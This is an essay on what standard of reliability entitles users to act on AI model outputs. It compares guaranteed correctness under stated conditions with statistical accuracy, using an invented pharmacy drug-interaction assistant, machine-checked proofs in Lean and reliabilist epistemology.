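# What Standard of Reliability Should License Users to Rely on Model Outputs

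## The question, its terms and a worked case

People often act on an AI model's output without checking it. A lawyer might file a brief containing a citation that a model supplied, or a pharmacist might tell a customer that two medicines are safe together because a program returned that answer. Acting this way can be reckless or sensible, depending on the case. Work on the difference draws on epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief), reliability engineering, and research into how people use automated tools. The central question is what standard of reliability a model must meet before a user may act on its output alone.

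The pharmacist has a customer waiting and no time to look up the combination, and the screen shows "yes, these can be taken together". Either a guarantee or a track record might entitle her to rely on that answer, and a tool can have one without the other. A guarantee would mean that the answer cannot be wrong as long as she typed the right names and the database behind it is correct. A track record would mean that the assistant has been right often enough on the queries that pharmacies actually send it.

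She may be unable to check the output before she has to act on it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), an analysis of how people oversee chatbots, concedes that in many decision-support settings independent verification is effectively impossible at the moment of decision. Documentation does not help much either. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give the example of a clinician who can in principle access a system's update notes but has no realistic chance of reading them during acute care. Even when there is time, checking for some errors would defeat the purpose of using the tool. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, points out that nothing in an output shows what the model left out, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

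Professional bodies already have to take positions on when users may rely on model outputs. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI allows a lawyer to check less where prior experience with a tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results". A critic in the National Law Review calls that guidance wrong. The opinion does not specify how much experience, or how good a record, would make the basis reasonable. Williams finds that New York's official documents call for error rates that nobody has produced.

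### Reliance, trust and weighing evidence

Reliance is believing or acting on an output without checking it independently. *Verification Without Distrust* lists three quick checks open to a chatbot user: looking at outside sources, regenerating the response, and asking the system to explain itself. Only the first is independent, because a model that is wrong about a drug can repeat the error in a regenerated response and give a fluent justification for it.

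Reliance is different from trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what it is. Annette Baier proposed that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance, such as reliance on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. For Baier the extra factor is an expectation of goodwill, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) observes that an AI system has no goodwill towards a patient and no motive to act in the patient's interests. The same paper reports another distinction, in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do and trusting them means judging what they ought to do.

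The pharmacist needs to predict whether the program's answer will be right, and she can consider that without deciding whether a program is the kind of thing anyone could trust. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) quotes a definition of mere reliance as acting "in light of the probability that technology will perform successfully", which closely fits her situation. Reliance also doesn't require certainty. On Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, relying on something means planning on its happening, and a person can do that while having doubts.

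Some writers define reliance more narrowly. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that reliance consists in action and trust in belief, because people rely on something when doing so is worthwhile but do not trust it for that reason. This explains why stakes and time pressure affect reliance. But a pharmacist who reads an answer, remembers it as fact and repeats it to a colleague the next week has also relied on it, so the wider definition, which covers belief as well as action, is more useful for model outputs.

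A user can also give an output some weight without letting it settle the matter. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two views of how to treat a system that outperforms its user. What he calls AI Preemptionism holds that the output replaces the user's own reasons for and against a claim. The argument for it is that if the system is right more often than the user, mixing in her own judgment risks making the result less accurate. The total evidence view holds that the output is a contributory reason, which the user adds to the reasons she already has. Lange prefers the total evidence view, partly because a system may have missed something that the user knows.

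The two views overlap more than their definitions suggest. Lange's version of the total evidence view still has the user defer by default. The user withholds or revisits that deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise, the user relies on the output. In practice, the views differ in how much the user's conclusion depends on the output. A pharmacist who half-remembers a warning about one of the drugs can usefully treat a moderately accurate answer as one consideration. If she has nothing else to go on, the risk of error depends entirely on the output, and the same accuracy may be too low.

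### Belief, knowledge and action

A standard of reliability might license users to believe a model's output with justification, to claim knowledge of it, or to act on it reasonably, and an argument that succeeds for one of these can fail for another.

A justified belief can be false. A pharmacist with excellent evidence for an answer, for example, may be justified in believing it even if it turns out to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether she must be able to cite that evidence. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, so the process's good record can be enough to justify the belief.

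A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and its truth is not a matter of luck. Suppose the pharmacist mistypes a drug name, the assistant guesses which drug she meant, and the guess happens to be correct. Her belief is true and the assistant's record may well justify it, yet it would be odd to say that she knows. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, reports a more general argument from Vandenburgh that even guaranteed predictive accuracy is not enough for knowledge, because the model must also register the right features and predict accurately in situations that did not occur but might have.

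Whether a user should act on an answer depends on what else she could do. If the customer can come back tomorrow, the pharmacist may have a well-justified belief and still do better to wait. If a patient is in danger and no one else is available to ask, she may reasonably act on an answer that she would hesitate to believe outright. Some philosophers hold that a person may treat a claim as settled in deciding what to do only if she knows it; others hold that the decision should depend on her degree of confidence. Grote and colleagues similarly separate predictions from decisions, because a model can predict well without making the clinicians who consult it any more reliable. Ideally, one would run a randomised trial to find out whether it does.

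"Appropriate reliance", a term Williams takes from research on human-computer interaction, is a different concept. It means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure how often users accept correct outputs and how often they catch incorrect ones. These rates are good measures of outcomes, but the pharmacist cannot use appropriate reliance as a rule, because she needs a standard she can apply before she knows whether the answer is right.

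Reliability may also be necessary for warranted reliance but not sufficient. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) treats accuracy and calibration (agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right) as necessary, but adds three conditions on the relation between user and system: epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice.

### Reliability "under given conditions"

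Engineers have a standard definition of reliability, and it contains the ambiguity at issue. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines reliability as an item's ability to work "as required, without failure", over a stated period and "under given conditions". NIST takes the wording from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary issued by two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The same words appear in *reliability* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. According to a note in that entry, the conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance.

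One can read this as a conditional guarantee that the item does not fail as long as the presupposed conditions hold. A single failure under those conditions then refutes the claim. But the dictionary also has an entry for reliability as a measure, which Electropedia (2015) defines as the *probability* of performing as required under given conditions. An item with a reliability of 0.98 in this sense will sometimes fail, and an occasional failure does not refute the claim. An older entry, Electropedia's *reliability* (2014), notes that the probability "is also called reliability".

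The phrase "under given conditions" appears in both definitions but has a different role in each. The guarantee rules out failures under those conditions and doesn't cover any others. For the probability, the conditions define the set of uses over which failures are counted. Another international standard's definition of software reliability, reproduced in the software firm Squoring's manual, makes this second role explicit. Under that definition, the probability depends on the system's inputs and use, because the inputs determine whether anyone encounters the software's faults.

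The Bureau of Indian Standards cautions that a reliability assessment estimates failure-free operation and does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct. An assistant could run for a year without crashing and still give bad advice every day. For a user deciding whether to rely on an output, the failure that matters is a wrong answer. Applied to answers rather than machines, statistical reliability is therefore the proportion of correct outputs over a stated population of uses.

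Machine learning calls nearly the same quantity "accuracy". In the usual set-up, as Grote and colleagues describe it, there is a probability distribution *P* over pairs (*X*, *Y*), where *X* is an input and *Y* its correct label, and a model is a function *f* from inputs to labels. The accuracy of *f* is the probability that *f*(*X*) = *Y* for a pair drawn from *P*. A model therefore has an accuracy only relative to a specified distribution.

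Two distributions matter to a user: the test distribution, which is how often different inputs occur in the evaluation data, and the deployment distribution, which is how often different inputs and situations occur in actual use. If the developers draw their test cases at random from the test distribution and never use them to choose the model, the success rate on the test is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on further cases from that distribution. The estimate applies only to that distribution, and the pharmacist's customers may come from a different one. NIST therefore asks that accuracy figures come with test sets representative of the conditions of expected use.

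### A pharmacy assistant

An invented case illustrates these terms with numbers. A pharmacy assistant tells users whether a patient can take two drugs together, and it receives 10,000 queries a month. For 7,000 of them, it copies the answer from an existing record and makes no errors, provided the records are right and current. Another 2,000 are routine queries that the model answers itself, with 90 errors. A further 900 concern unusual combinations and also produce 90 errors. The last 100 are garbled (for example, a truncated drug name or two questions run together), and the assistant gets 60 of them wrong. In total, it makes 240 errors in 10,000 answers, an accuracy of 97.6%.

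A specialist clinic then adopts the same assistant. Its patients take rarer drugs in less common combinations, and its staff type their queries in a hurry. The assistant's error rate for each kind of query does not change.

| Kind of query | Error rate | Pharmacy: queries | Pharmacy: errors | Clinic: queries | Clinic: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a record | 0% (if the records are right and current) | 7,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
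| Routine, answered by the model | 4.5% | 2,000 | 90 | 2,000 | 90 |
| Unusual combination | 10% | 900 | 90 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Garbled | 60% | 100 | 60 | 1,000 | 600 |
| All | depends on the mix | 10,000 | 240 | 10,000 | 1,090 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the four kinds of query, weighted by each kind's share of the queries. For the pharmacy this gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.955 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.976. For the clinic it gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.955 + 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.891. The same model's error rate is therefore more than four times as high at the clinic as at the pharmacy.

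Suppose the developers had tested the assistant on 10,000 queries drawn at random from the pharmacy's mix. Chance alone would rarely move their result more than about 0.3 percentage points from 97.6%. The assistant would still do 8.5 points worse at the clinic than the test result suggested, and a larger test of the same kind would not have revealed this.

Under the conditional-guarantee standard, a user may rely on an output if it cannot be wrong as long as the presupposed conditions hold. The assistant's conditions are that the query names the drugs the user means, that a record matches the query, and that the record is right and current. Users may therefore rely on the 7,000 copied answers at the pharmacy and 3,000 at the clinic, but on no others, even though 2,760 of the pharmacy's other 3,000 answers are correct. In terms of appropriate reliance, a pharmacist who follows this standard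 accepts about 72% of the correct answers and, while the conditions hold, none of the wrong ones.

On the standard of statistical reliability, a user may rely on an output if a high enough proportion of outputs is correct across the relevant population of uses. If the bar is 95%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the population is each site's whole monthly traffic, the pharmacist may rely on all 10,000 answers, including those to garbled queries. She then accepts every correct answer but catches none of the 240 errors. At the clinic, 89.1% of answers are correct, so the same bar does not license reliance on any answer, even the 3,000 copied from records.

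## Guaranteed correctness under presupposed conditions

A pharmacist who relies only on copied answers makes no mistakes as long as the presupposed conditions hold. Her policy resembles infallibilism, the view that a person knows something only if she could not be wrong about it. Few philosophers hold this view today, because it seems that a person could be wrong about almost anything. In *How to be an Infallibilist*, Dutant (2016) quotes Stewart Cohen's remark that acceptance of the opposite view is "virtually universal". Dutant thinks the majority has rejected a bad version of infallibilism, and the version he defends applies well to machines.

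### What it takes to be unable to be wrong

On Dutant's account, a belief is infallible if it belongs to a kind that has no false members. The kind must be defined by features that matter to knowledge, such as how the person formed the belief, on what basis and in what surroundings. One of his examples is a foolish method for identifying prime numbers. The user consults a correct list for numbers below 20, but for numbers above 20 the user adds up the digits and calls the number prime if the sum is prime. This method gives the right answer for 47, whose digits add up to 11, and the wrong answer for 49, whose digits add up to 13.

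47 is necessarily prime, so what the user believes could not have been false. His belief is still fallible in Dutant's sense, because the same method produces a false belief about 49. Fallibility in this sense depends on whether the method ever gives a wrong answer, and this test applies as easily to a program as to a person.

Climenhaga (2023), in *How Infallibilists Can Have It All*, sets a higher standard by equating knowledge with certainty. On one view of what people can be certain of, they know only truths of reason and facts about their own minds, so a pharmacist could never learn anything about drugs from a screen. Climenhaga treats this as a possible drawback of the theory, not a refutation. He also argues that several rival theories, including those that require a reliable process, would agree with infallibilism on exactly which cases are knowledge if they were revised slightly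 and demanded the maximum of whatever they require. If he is right, the two standards for relying on a model differ only because statistical reliability sets its threshold below 100%.

For a model, let C stand for the presupposed conditions. The conditional guarantee is then:

> Whenever C holds and the model outputs *p*, *p* is true.

For the copied answers, C is that the query names the intended drugs and matches a record that is right and current.

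The guarantee has the form "if C, this answer is right". To conclude that the answer is right, the pharmacist has to supply C as a premise herself. Much of the philosophical work behind the idea concerns when a person may take something like C for granted.

### Which possibilities a user may set aside

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske argues that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. One of his reasons is that information should survive copying. If a record carries the information that two drugs are compatible, and a screen carries the information that the record contains this entry, then the screen should carry the information that the drugs are compatible. If each link could carry information despite a small chance of error, a long enough chain would end in a message that is probably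 wrong.

Almost no real instrument reaches a probability of 1 if one counts everything that might go wrong, so Dretske takes certain channel conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's reading depends on the voltage, but also on the resistance of its leads and the stiffness of its spring. As long as the leads and the spring stay the same, the reading varies only with the voltage, and the user learns the voltage from it. If the spring's stiffness drifts from day to day, it is no longer a channel condition, and the same reading is compatible with several voltages. The correctness of the pharmacy's database could likewise be a channel condition if errors in it are not a real possibility. If its maintainers regularly fall weeks behind on new warnings, its correctness is not a channel condition, even if the pharmacist assumes it is.

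In "Elusive Knowledge" (1996), David Lewis held that someone knows *p* if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, except those that it is proper to ignore. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, sort his rules for proper ignoring by what they do. The rules of reliability, method and conservatism let people ignore cases in which perception, memory, testimony or other ordinary ways of forming beliefs go wrong. Other rules forbid ignoring what is actually the case, any possibility to which the person herself gives substantial credence, any possibility to which the people discussing her case are paying attention, and any possibility that resembles one of these closely enough.

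These rules are fairly strict when applied to the pharmacist. If no record matched her query, she may not presuppose that one did. If she knows that three answers in ten do not come from records, she presumably gives that possibility substantial credence, so she may not ignore it even when the answer in front of her was copied from a record. Under the rule about attention, a notice below the answer warning that the assistant can make mistakes would remove knowledge she would otherwise have had, because it would draw her attention to possible errors. It would be odd for a standard of reliance to depend on a notice that changes none of the answers.

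Goodman and Salow's own theory replaces Lewis's rules, including the one about attention, with a ranking of situations by how normal they are. In their main example, Bjorn steps on a cheap digital scale, which reads 175.4 pounds. Many weights are compatible with that reading, but the further his weight is from it, the less normal the situation. On the simplest version of the theory, Bjorn knows whatever is true in every situation that both fits the reading and is not *sufficiently* less normal than his actual one.

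Suppose a situation is sufficiently less normal than the actual one if the scale's error in it is at least one pound larger. The scale reads 175.4 pounds. If Bjorn weighs 175.4 pounds, he learns that his weight is less than 1 pound from the reading. If he weighs 173.4 pounds, so that the scale is off by 2 pounds, he learns only that his weight is less than 3 pounds from the reading. In general, if the scale is off by *e* pounds, he learns that his weight is less than *e* + 1 pounds from the reading. What he learns is always true, but he learns less as the scale's error grows.

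Goodman and Salow contrast this with a simpler picture, on which conditions are either normal or abnormal and a person in abnormal conditions learns nothing beyond the reading itself. A conditional guarantee with a yes-or-no C follows the simpler picture. That does little harm when the question is whether a patient can take two drugs together, since an answer to that question cannot be slightly wrong. For a dose in milligrams, a guarantee that loosens as conditions worsen would describe the user's position better. (Peter Graham also appeals to normal circumstances, but he uses them to fix the cases over which to measure reliability.)

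*Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2021) uses probability to define how abnormal a situation must be before a person may rule it out. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, an observer may believe in advance that heads will come up within seven flips, because the probability of that is 1 − (1/2)^7, or 99.2%. The probability for six flips is only 98.4%. If the coin then lands heads on the first flip, the observer knew in advance that heads would come up within seven.

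An observer who watches this game every day will still be wrong about three times a year, since one game in 128 needs more than seven flips. Her false beliefs on those days do not count as knowledge, so knowledge continues to exclude error. An infallibilist theory of what she knows is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 1% in what she believes. The theory's probabilities match the error rate here because the coin is fair. In general, they are the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, which may differ from how often things happen.

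### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics is the strongest case for a conditional guarantee, because a valid proof logically rules out error, however abnormal the situation. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which took the computer over a month to check, and no human could go through the calculation step by step.

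*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes the philosophical dispute that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who believes the theorem because of the computer's output also relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. Since only experience can support that premise, he concluded that the theorem was an empirical finding, like a result from laboratory equipment.

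Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that the mathematicians need no such premise. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she has already proved a lemma and carry on from there, without first testing her memory and inferring the lemma from its good record. Burge held that she is entitled to use the lemma unless she has reason to think her memory has failed. He gave Appel and Haken's program the same status as her memory, because it carried out reasoning that they understood at every stage and could in principle have done themselves.

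Tymoczko's premise is a claim of statistical reliability. Burge's entitlement doesn't need such a claim, but it doesn't guarantee correctness either. Evidence that the computer was malfunctioning would remove the entitlement, and an unnoticed malfunction could leave the mathematicians justified in believing something false. Burge and Tymoczko disagree about what kind of warrant the mathematicians have, and settling that would not change how often the mathematicians are wrong. Whichever kind of warrant they have, the theorem is guaranteed to be true if the program checks each case correctly and those are the cases that matter.

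Duede and Davey agree with Burge about the four colour theorem but deny that his argument extends to neural networks. They imagine a network that classifies graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours. It has never misclassified a test graph, and it now classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases as colourable. Nobody can say what procedure the network follows, so a mathematician cannot regard it as carrying out her reasoning on her behalf. Its record gives her good inductive grounds for believing the result, much as Burge thought people could have inductive grounds for believing a mathematical genius whose explanations no one understands. Duede and Davey do not think such grounds amount to mathematical knowledge.

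Their solution is to attach a proof checker to the opaque model. The model must produce a formal proof along with its claim, and a separate program verifies that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. People understand what the checker does, so they can know from its report that the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long to read and nobody knows how the model found it.

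With a checker in place, the model's track record does not affect whether an accepted result is true. Suppose only one in a hundred of a model's attempted proofs is valid. A sound checker rejects the other 99, and the user can rely on the one that passes just as much as if the model never made mistakes. A weaker model only reduces coverage, the share of uses in which the user has something to rely on.

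Such a guarantee covers only part of the mathematical work that OpenAI released in October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

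Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction on which two further papers depended. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. These figures are not an error rate, because some revisions only clarified hypotheses or updated a citation, and readers had only just begun to read the collection.

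A proof checker catches mistakes like a wrong sign in a central argument, provided someone has formalised the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

The 42% is also an average over the whole collection, and the share may be much lower among the manuscripts an individual reader needs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected to his work in number theory. According to Infobae, only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification. How much a guarantee covers therefore depends on which outputs a user needs, just as accuracy does. Two months earlier, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean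 certificate*, OpenAI had published a much smaller set of ten results, with a Lean proof for each.

Even a Lean proof guarantees a result only under certain conditions. The checker must never accept an invalid step, and the computer must run it correctly. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof reduces the risk of error but does not remove it. The proof must also contain no hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author add axioms or fill a gap with a placeholder that triggers only a warning, so someone has to check what the finished proof depends on.

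The hardest condition to meet is that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. A checker tests a proof against the formal statement but cannot test whether that statement matches the mathematician's intent. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who overlooks this when transcribing a conjecture may write a statement that is easy to prove for reasons unrelated to the original question. The proof then passes and the formal theorem is true, but the conjecture is still open. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection listed in the Lean package index Reservoir, expect such mistakes and ask contributors to fix "misformalisations".

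The pharmacist's conditions are similar. Her query has to name the drugs she means, just as the formal statement has to express the intended conjecture, and the records serve as the axioms. The records are a weaker foundation, though, because they contain empirical claims about drugs and can go out of date.

### Ruling out trivial conditions

Every model satisfies the conditional guarantee for some choice of C. If C is "the model is right", then *p* is true whenever C holds and the model outputs *p*. By this standard, a program that answers by tossing a coin has as good a guarantee as Lean. The standard therefore excludes no model unless it restricts what can count as C.

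Dutant faces the same problem, since every true belief belongs to a kind with no false members, namely the true beliefs. He answers that truth alone does not make two beliefs relevantly different. Suppose someone judges by eye that a pen is less than two inches long. He is right, but he would have made the same judgement about a pen a tenth of an inch longer and been wrong. The two judgements are alike in everything that matters to knowledge, so he doesn't know that the pen is less than two inches long. Likewise, C must separate a model's right outputs from its wrong ones by some feature other than their being right.

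One must therefore be able to state C without mentioning whether the output is correct, but this requirement is not enough. At the end of the month, someone could list the 9,760 queries that the pharmacy assistant answered correctly and define C as "the query is on this list". The definition does not mention correctness, and none of the listed answers is wrong. Dutant holds that it counts against a theory if it can fit the facts about knowledge only by grouping beliefs arbitrarily. The list is arbitrary in this way, because nothing about it explains why those answers were right.

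A usable C should therefore describe something about the input, the process or the surroundings that explains why there are no errors, and someone should specify it before finding out which outputs are correct. "The assistant copied the answer from a matching record" meets the first requirement, and can meet the second if it is specified in advance. It should also be possible to establish that C holds without first establishing that the output is right. Otherwise C doesn't help someone who consults the model because she doesn't know the answer.

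The condition that the record is right and current only just meets these criteria. A copied answer is right exactly when the record is, so presupposing a correct record comes close to presupposing a correct answer. The condition is still acceptable because the database's maintainers can check a record against the pharmacological literature before anyone sends a query. But the guarantee then covers only whether the assistant copies the record correctly, not whether the pharmacology in it is correct. For that, a pharmacist who uses a copied answer has to rely on the maintainers' track record.

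Goodman and Salow's notion of normality raises a related difficulty. In *Epistemology Normalized*, they mostly explain normality by its role in their theory of knowledge instead of defining it independently. Dutant, who takes the same approach, points out that a theory can have testable consequences without an independent definition. That may be a good defence of a theory of knowledge, but a user who wants to find out whether she can rely on a reading needs conditions she can identify without already knowing what she is in a position to know.

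### How little the standard licenses

If trivial conditions are excluded, few outputs may qualify. At the clinic, 7,000 of the 10,000 answers have no guarantee, although the assistant gets 5,910 of those right. The problem is worse for the open-ended answers people often want from a language model, because it is hard to state non-trivial conditions under which they could not be wrong.

This worry is weaker when it rests only on the possibility of deception. For almost any belief about the world, one can imagine a demon who produces the same experiences and makes the belief false. If that possibility counted against knowledge, people would know almost nothing. Dutant replies that the demon's victim forms beliefs by different processes in very different circumstances, so the victim's false beliefs are not of the same kind as ordinary true ones. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of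 sabotage to a pharmacy's database does not cancel the guarantee if nobody has sabotaged it.

Chance is harder to set aside, because many ordinary processes depend on it. Milk poured into tea has some tiny probability of staying in a lump. If any chance of error ruled out knowledge, nobody could know that the milk had mixed. Dutant compares a lottery of about a million tickets with a toss of twenty fair coins, which has about a one in a million chance of landing all heads. He suggests that a person can know that the coins will not all land heads but cannot know that a particular ticket will lose. Twenty heads would be an abnormal result, whereas any ticket would be as normal a winner as any other.

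This helps with rare hardware faults, which do seem abnormal, but much less with the assistant's own answers. When the model answers a routine query itself, it is wrong 4.5% of the time, and nothing in the example marks those errors as abnormal. The wrong answers come from the same process as the right ones and look the same on the screen, so they are more like winning lottery tickets than like twenty heads. An infallibilist who accepts Dutant's treatment of chance should still conclude that the pharmacist doesn't know these answers to be right.

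In some fields, developers can increase a guarantee's coverage by doing more verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports on the solution OpenAI proposed in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's figures, its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. No comparable checker can prove from axioms that two drugs are safe together.

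Another way to widen coverage is to claim less. If the assistant's output were "the database lists no interaction between these drugs", it would be correct even if the database had missed one, so C could be weaker. Bjorn does something similar when he concludes only that he weighs about 175 pounds. But the customer wants to know whether the drugs are safe together, and the pharmacist would have to work that out from the database entry on her own.

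### When the user cannot see whether the conditions hold

The assistant displays copied answers and its own answers in the same way, so the pharmacist may not be able to tell when she is looking at a copied answer, which cannot be wrong. On Dutant's view, she may still know the answer, because knowledge depends on the kind of belief she has, not on whether she can identify that kind. Burge's entitlement does not require her to have evidence that the process is working, but it does require that she have no reason for doubt, and her knowledge that many answers are not copies gives her one. Even if she knows the answer, she cannot follow the rule "rely on the answer when C holds" if she cannot tell when C holds.

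She may still know how *often* C holds, and the guarantee then limits how often the assistant can be wrong. Let E be the event that an answer is wrong, and let P give frequencies in the deployment distribution. Every error occurs either when C holds or when it fails, so:

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

The guarantee means that P(E | C) = 0, which removes the first term. Since P(E | not C) cannot be greater than 1, it follows that:

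P(E) ≤ P(not C)

At the pharmacy, C fails for 3,000 of the 10,000 queries, so the error rate is at most 30%. At the clinic, C fails for 7,000, so the error rate is at most 70%. The actual rates are 2.4% and 10.9%. The bounds are much higher because the guarantee doesn't cover answers outside C, so they allow for all of those answers being wrong. The assistant gets only 8% of them wrong at the pharmacy and 15.6% at the clinic. A pharmacist who knew only the guarantee and how often C holds could not show that the assistant meets a 95% bar, even though it does.

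Suppose the developers now label every copied answer, and no others, "matched record". The pharmacist can rely on the 7,000 labelled answers and look up the other 3,000, which include all 240 errors. The clinic's staff can rely on 3,000 answers, whereas they could rely on none when the 95% bar was applied to the site's whole traffic. Users can now tell which answers the guarantee covers, although the answers themselves haven't changed.

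Labels can be wrong too. Suppose the pharmacy's label appears on all 7,000 copied answers and also on 100 answers that the model produced itself, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among labelled answers is then 10 in 7,100, or 0.14%. The original guarantee still holds for every answer that came from a matching record, but the pharmacist responds to the label, and some labelled answers didn't come from one. By the same bound as before, at most 1.4% of labelled answers can be wrong, because C fails for 100 of the 7,100.

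The 0.14% error rate applies only to the pharmacy, where the faulty label appears on one in thirty of the answers the model produces itself. If that proportion is the same at the clinic, and a tenth of the mislabelled answers are again wrong, the clinic will have about 23 errors among 3,233 labelled answers. That is 0.7%, five times the pharmacy's rate. The label also doesn't show whether a record is correct. If 14 of the pharmacy's 7,000 copied answers came from outdated records and were wrong, its labelled answers would contain 24 errors, or 0.34%.

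So if users can be wrong about whether a guarantee's conditions hold, the guarantee gives them only a certain frequency of correct outputs. Mathematicians who use Lean face this problem whenever they have to judge whether a formal statement expresses what they meant, since they will sometimes judge wrongly. Bjorn faces it too, as Goodman and Salow suggest that he could know his scale is not too unreliable because someone told him or because he tested it repeatedly with standard weights. The pharmacist could similarly test the label by counting the errors in a sample of labelled answers.

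## Statistical reliability as grounds for belief

Testing a sample gives the pharmacist a success rate, and process reliabilism explains how a success rate could entitle her to believe an answer. Alvin Goldman set out the theory in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs, such as good eyesight or recent memory. A lucky guess is true but unjustified, because guessing is unreliable. The believer need not be able to explain or defend the process, so a child who has never heard of optics can be justified in believing that there is a dog in front of her.

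For an accurate model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no good reason to doubt it.
2. When a user reads an output and believes it, the process behind her belief consists of the model's computation and her own reading of the result.
3. The model's outputs are mostly true over the relevant uses.
4. The user mostly reads and understands the outputs correctly.
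5. So her belief in the output is justified.

Premise 1 is Goldman's theory, which doesn't set an exact proportion of true beliefs that a process must produce to count as reliable. Premise 2 extends the theory to machines. Reliabilists usually discuss perception, introspection and testimony. Relying on a model most resembles relying on testimony, since someone who believes a colleague also depends on a process that took place partly in another person's head. Premise 3 is a factual claim, and its truth depends on which uses one counts. The pharmacy assistant is right 97.6% of the time over all queries but only 40% of the time over garbled ones. This is an instance of the generality problem, which arises because one belief falls under many processes with different reliabilities. Premise 4 is easy to forget, but if the pharmacist misreads one answer in a hundred, only about 96.6% of her beliefs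 will be true.

Under this argument, a user's belief is justified if the model's outputs are in fact mostly true, even if no one has tested them. But a hospital deciding whether its staff may rely on a model needs evidence for premise 3, and the kind of evidence it needs depends on what "mostly true" means.

### Frequency and propensity

A model's reliability can mean the proportion of its actual outputs that are correct (the frequency reading) or its tendency to produce correct outputs, including for queries that nobody has sent yet (the propensity reading). Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, attributes the frequency reading to Goldman and prefers the propensity reading. He follows William Alston, who held that a reliable instrument "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases" if those cases arose.

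Durán does not argue at length for Alston's definition, but it has the advantage of covering cases that have not occurred. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a one in sixteen chance of getting its first four right. If it does, its frequency of correct answers is 100%, though its propensity to answer correctly is still 50%. An assistant installed this morning has no frequency of correct answers because it has not answered any questions, but it may already be reliable or unreliable.

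A long record of success can also mislead. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) includes the case of an Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed when converting the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, because the number was too large to fit. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, but it had no tendency to succeed on Ariane 5's trajectory.

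The drawback is that nobody can count the outputs a model *would* have produced. People have to infer the propensity from the outputs they have seen or from what they know about how the model works. Durán writes that if failures persist, the propensity shifts until the algorithm is unreliable. Unless the model or its surroundings have changed, it would be more accurate to say that persistent failures show that the propensity was low all along.

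### Computational reliabilism

Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a user is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. The theory adds to Goldman's an account of how people can judge an algorithm reliable without understanding its internal workings. Durán compares the algorithm to a microscope, whose reliability depends on the optics behind its construction, the training of the people who use it, and a scientific community able to accept or reject what they report seeing. He calls the equivalents for algorithms "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three kinds.

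The first kind of indicator concerns technical performance. If a model forecasts how a patient's disease will progress, researchers can compare its forecasts with records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Indicators can also count against an algorithm, as they did for the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its software had undergone too little testing, displayed cryptic error messages and had no backup safety mechanism.

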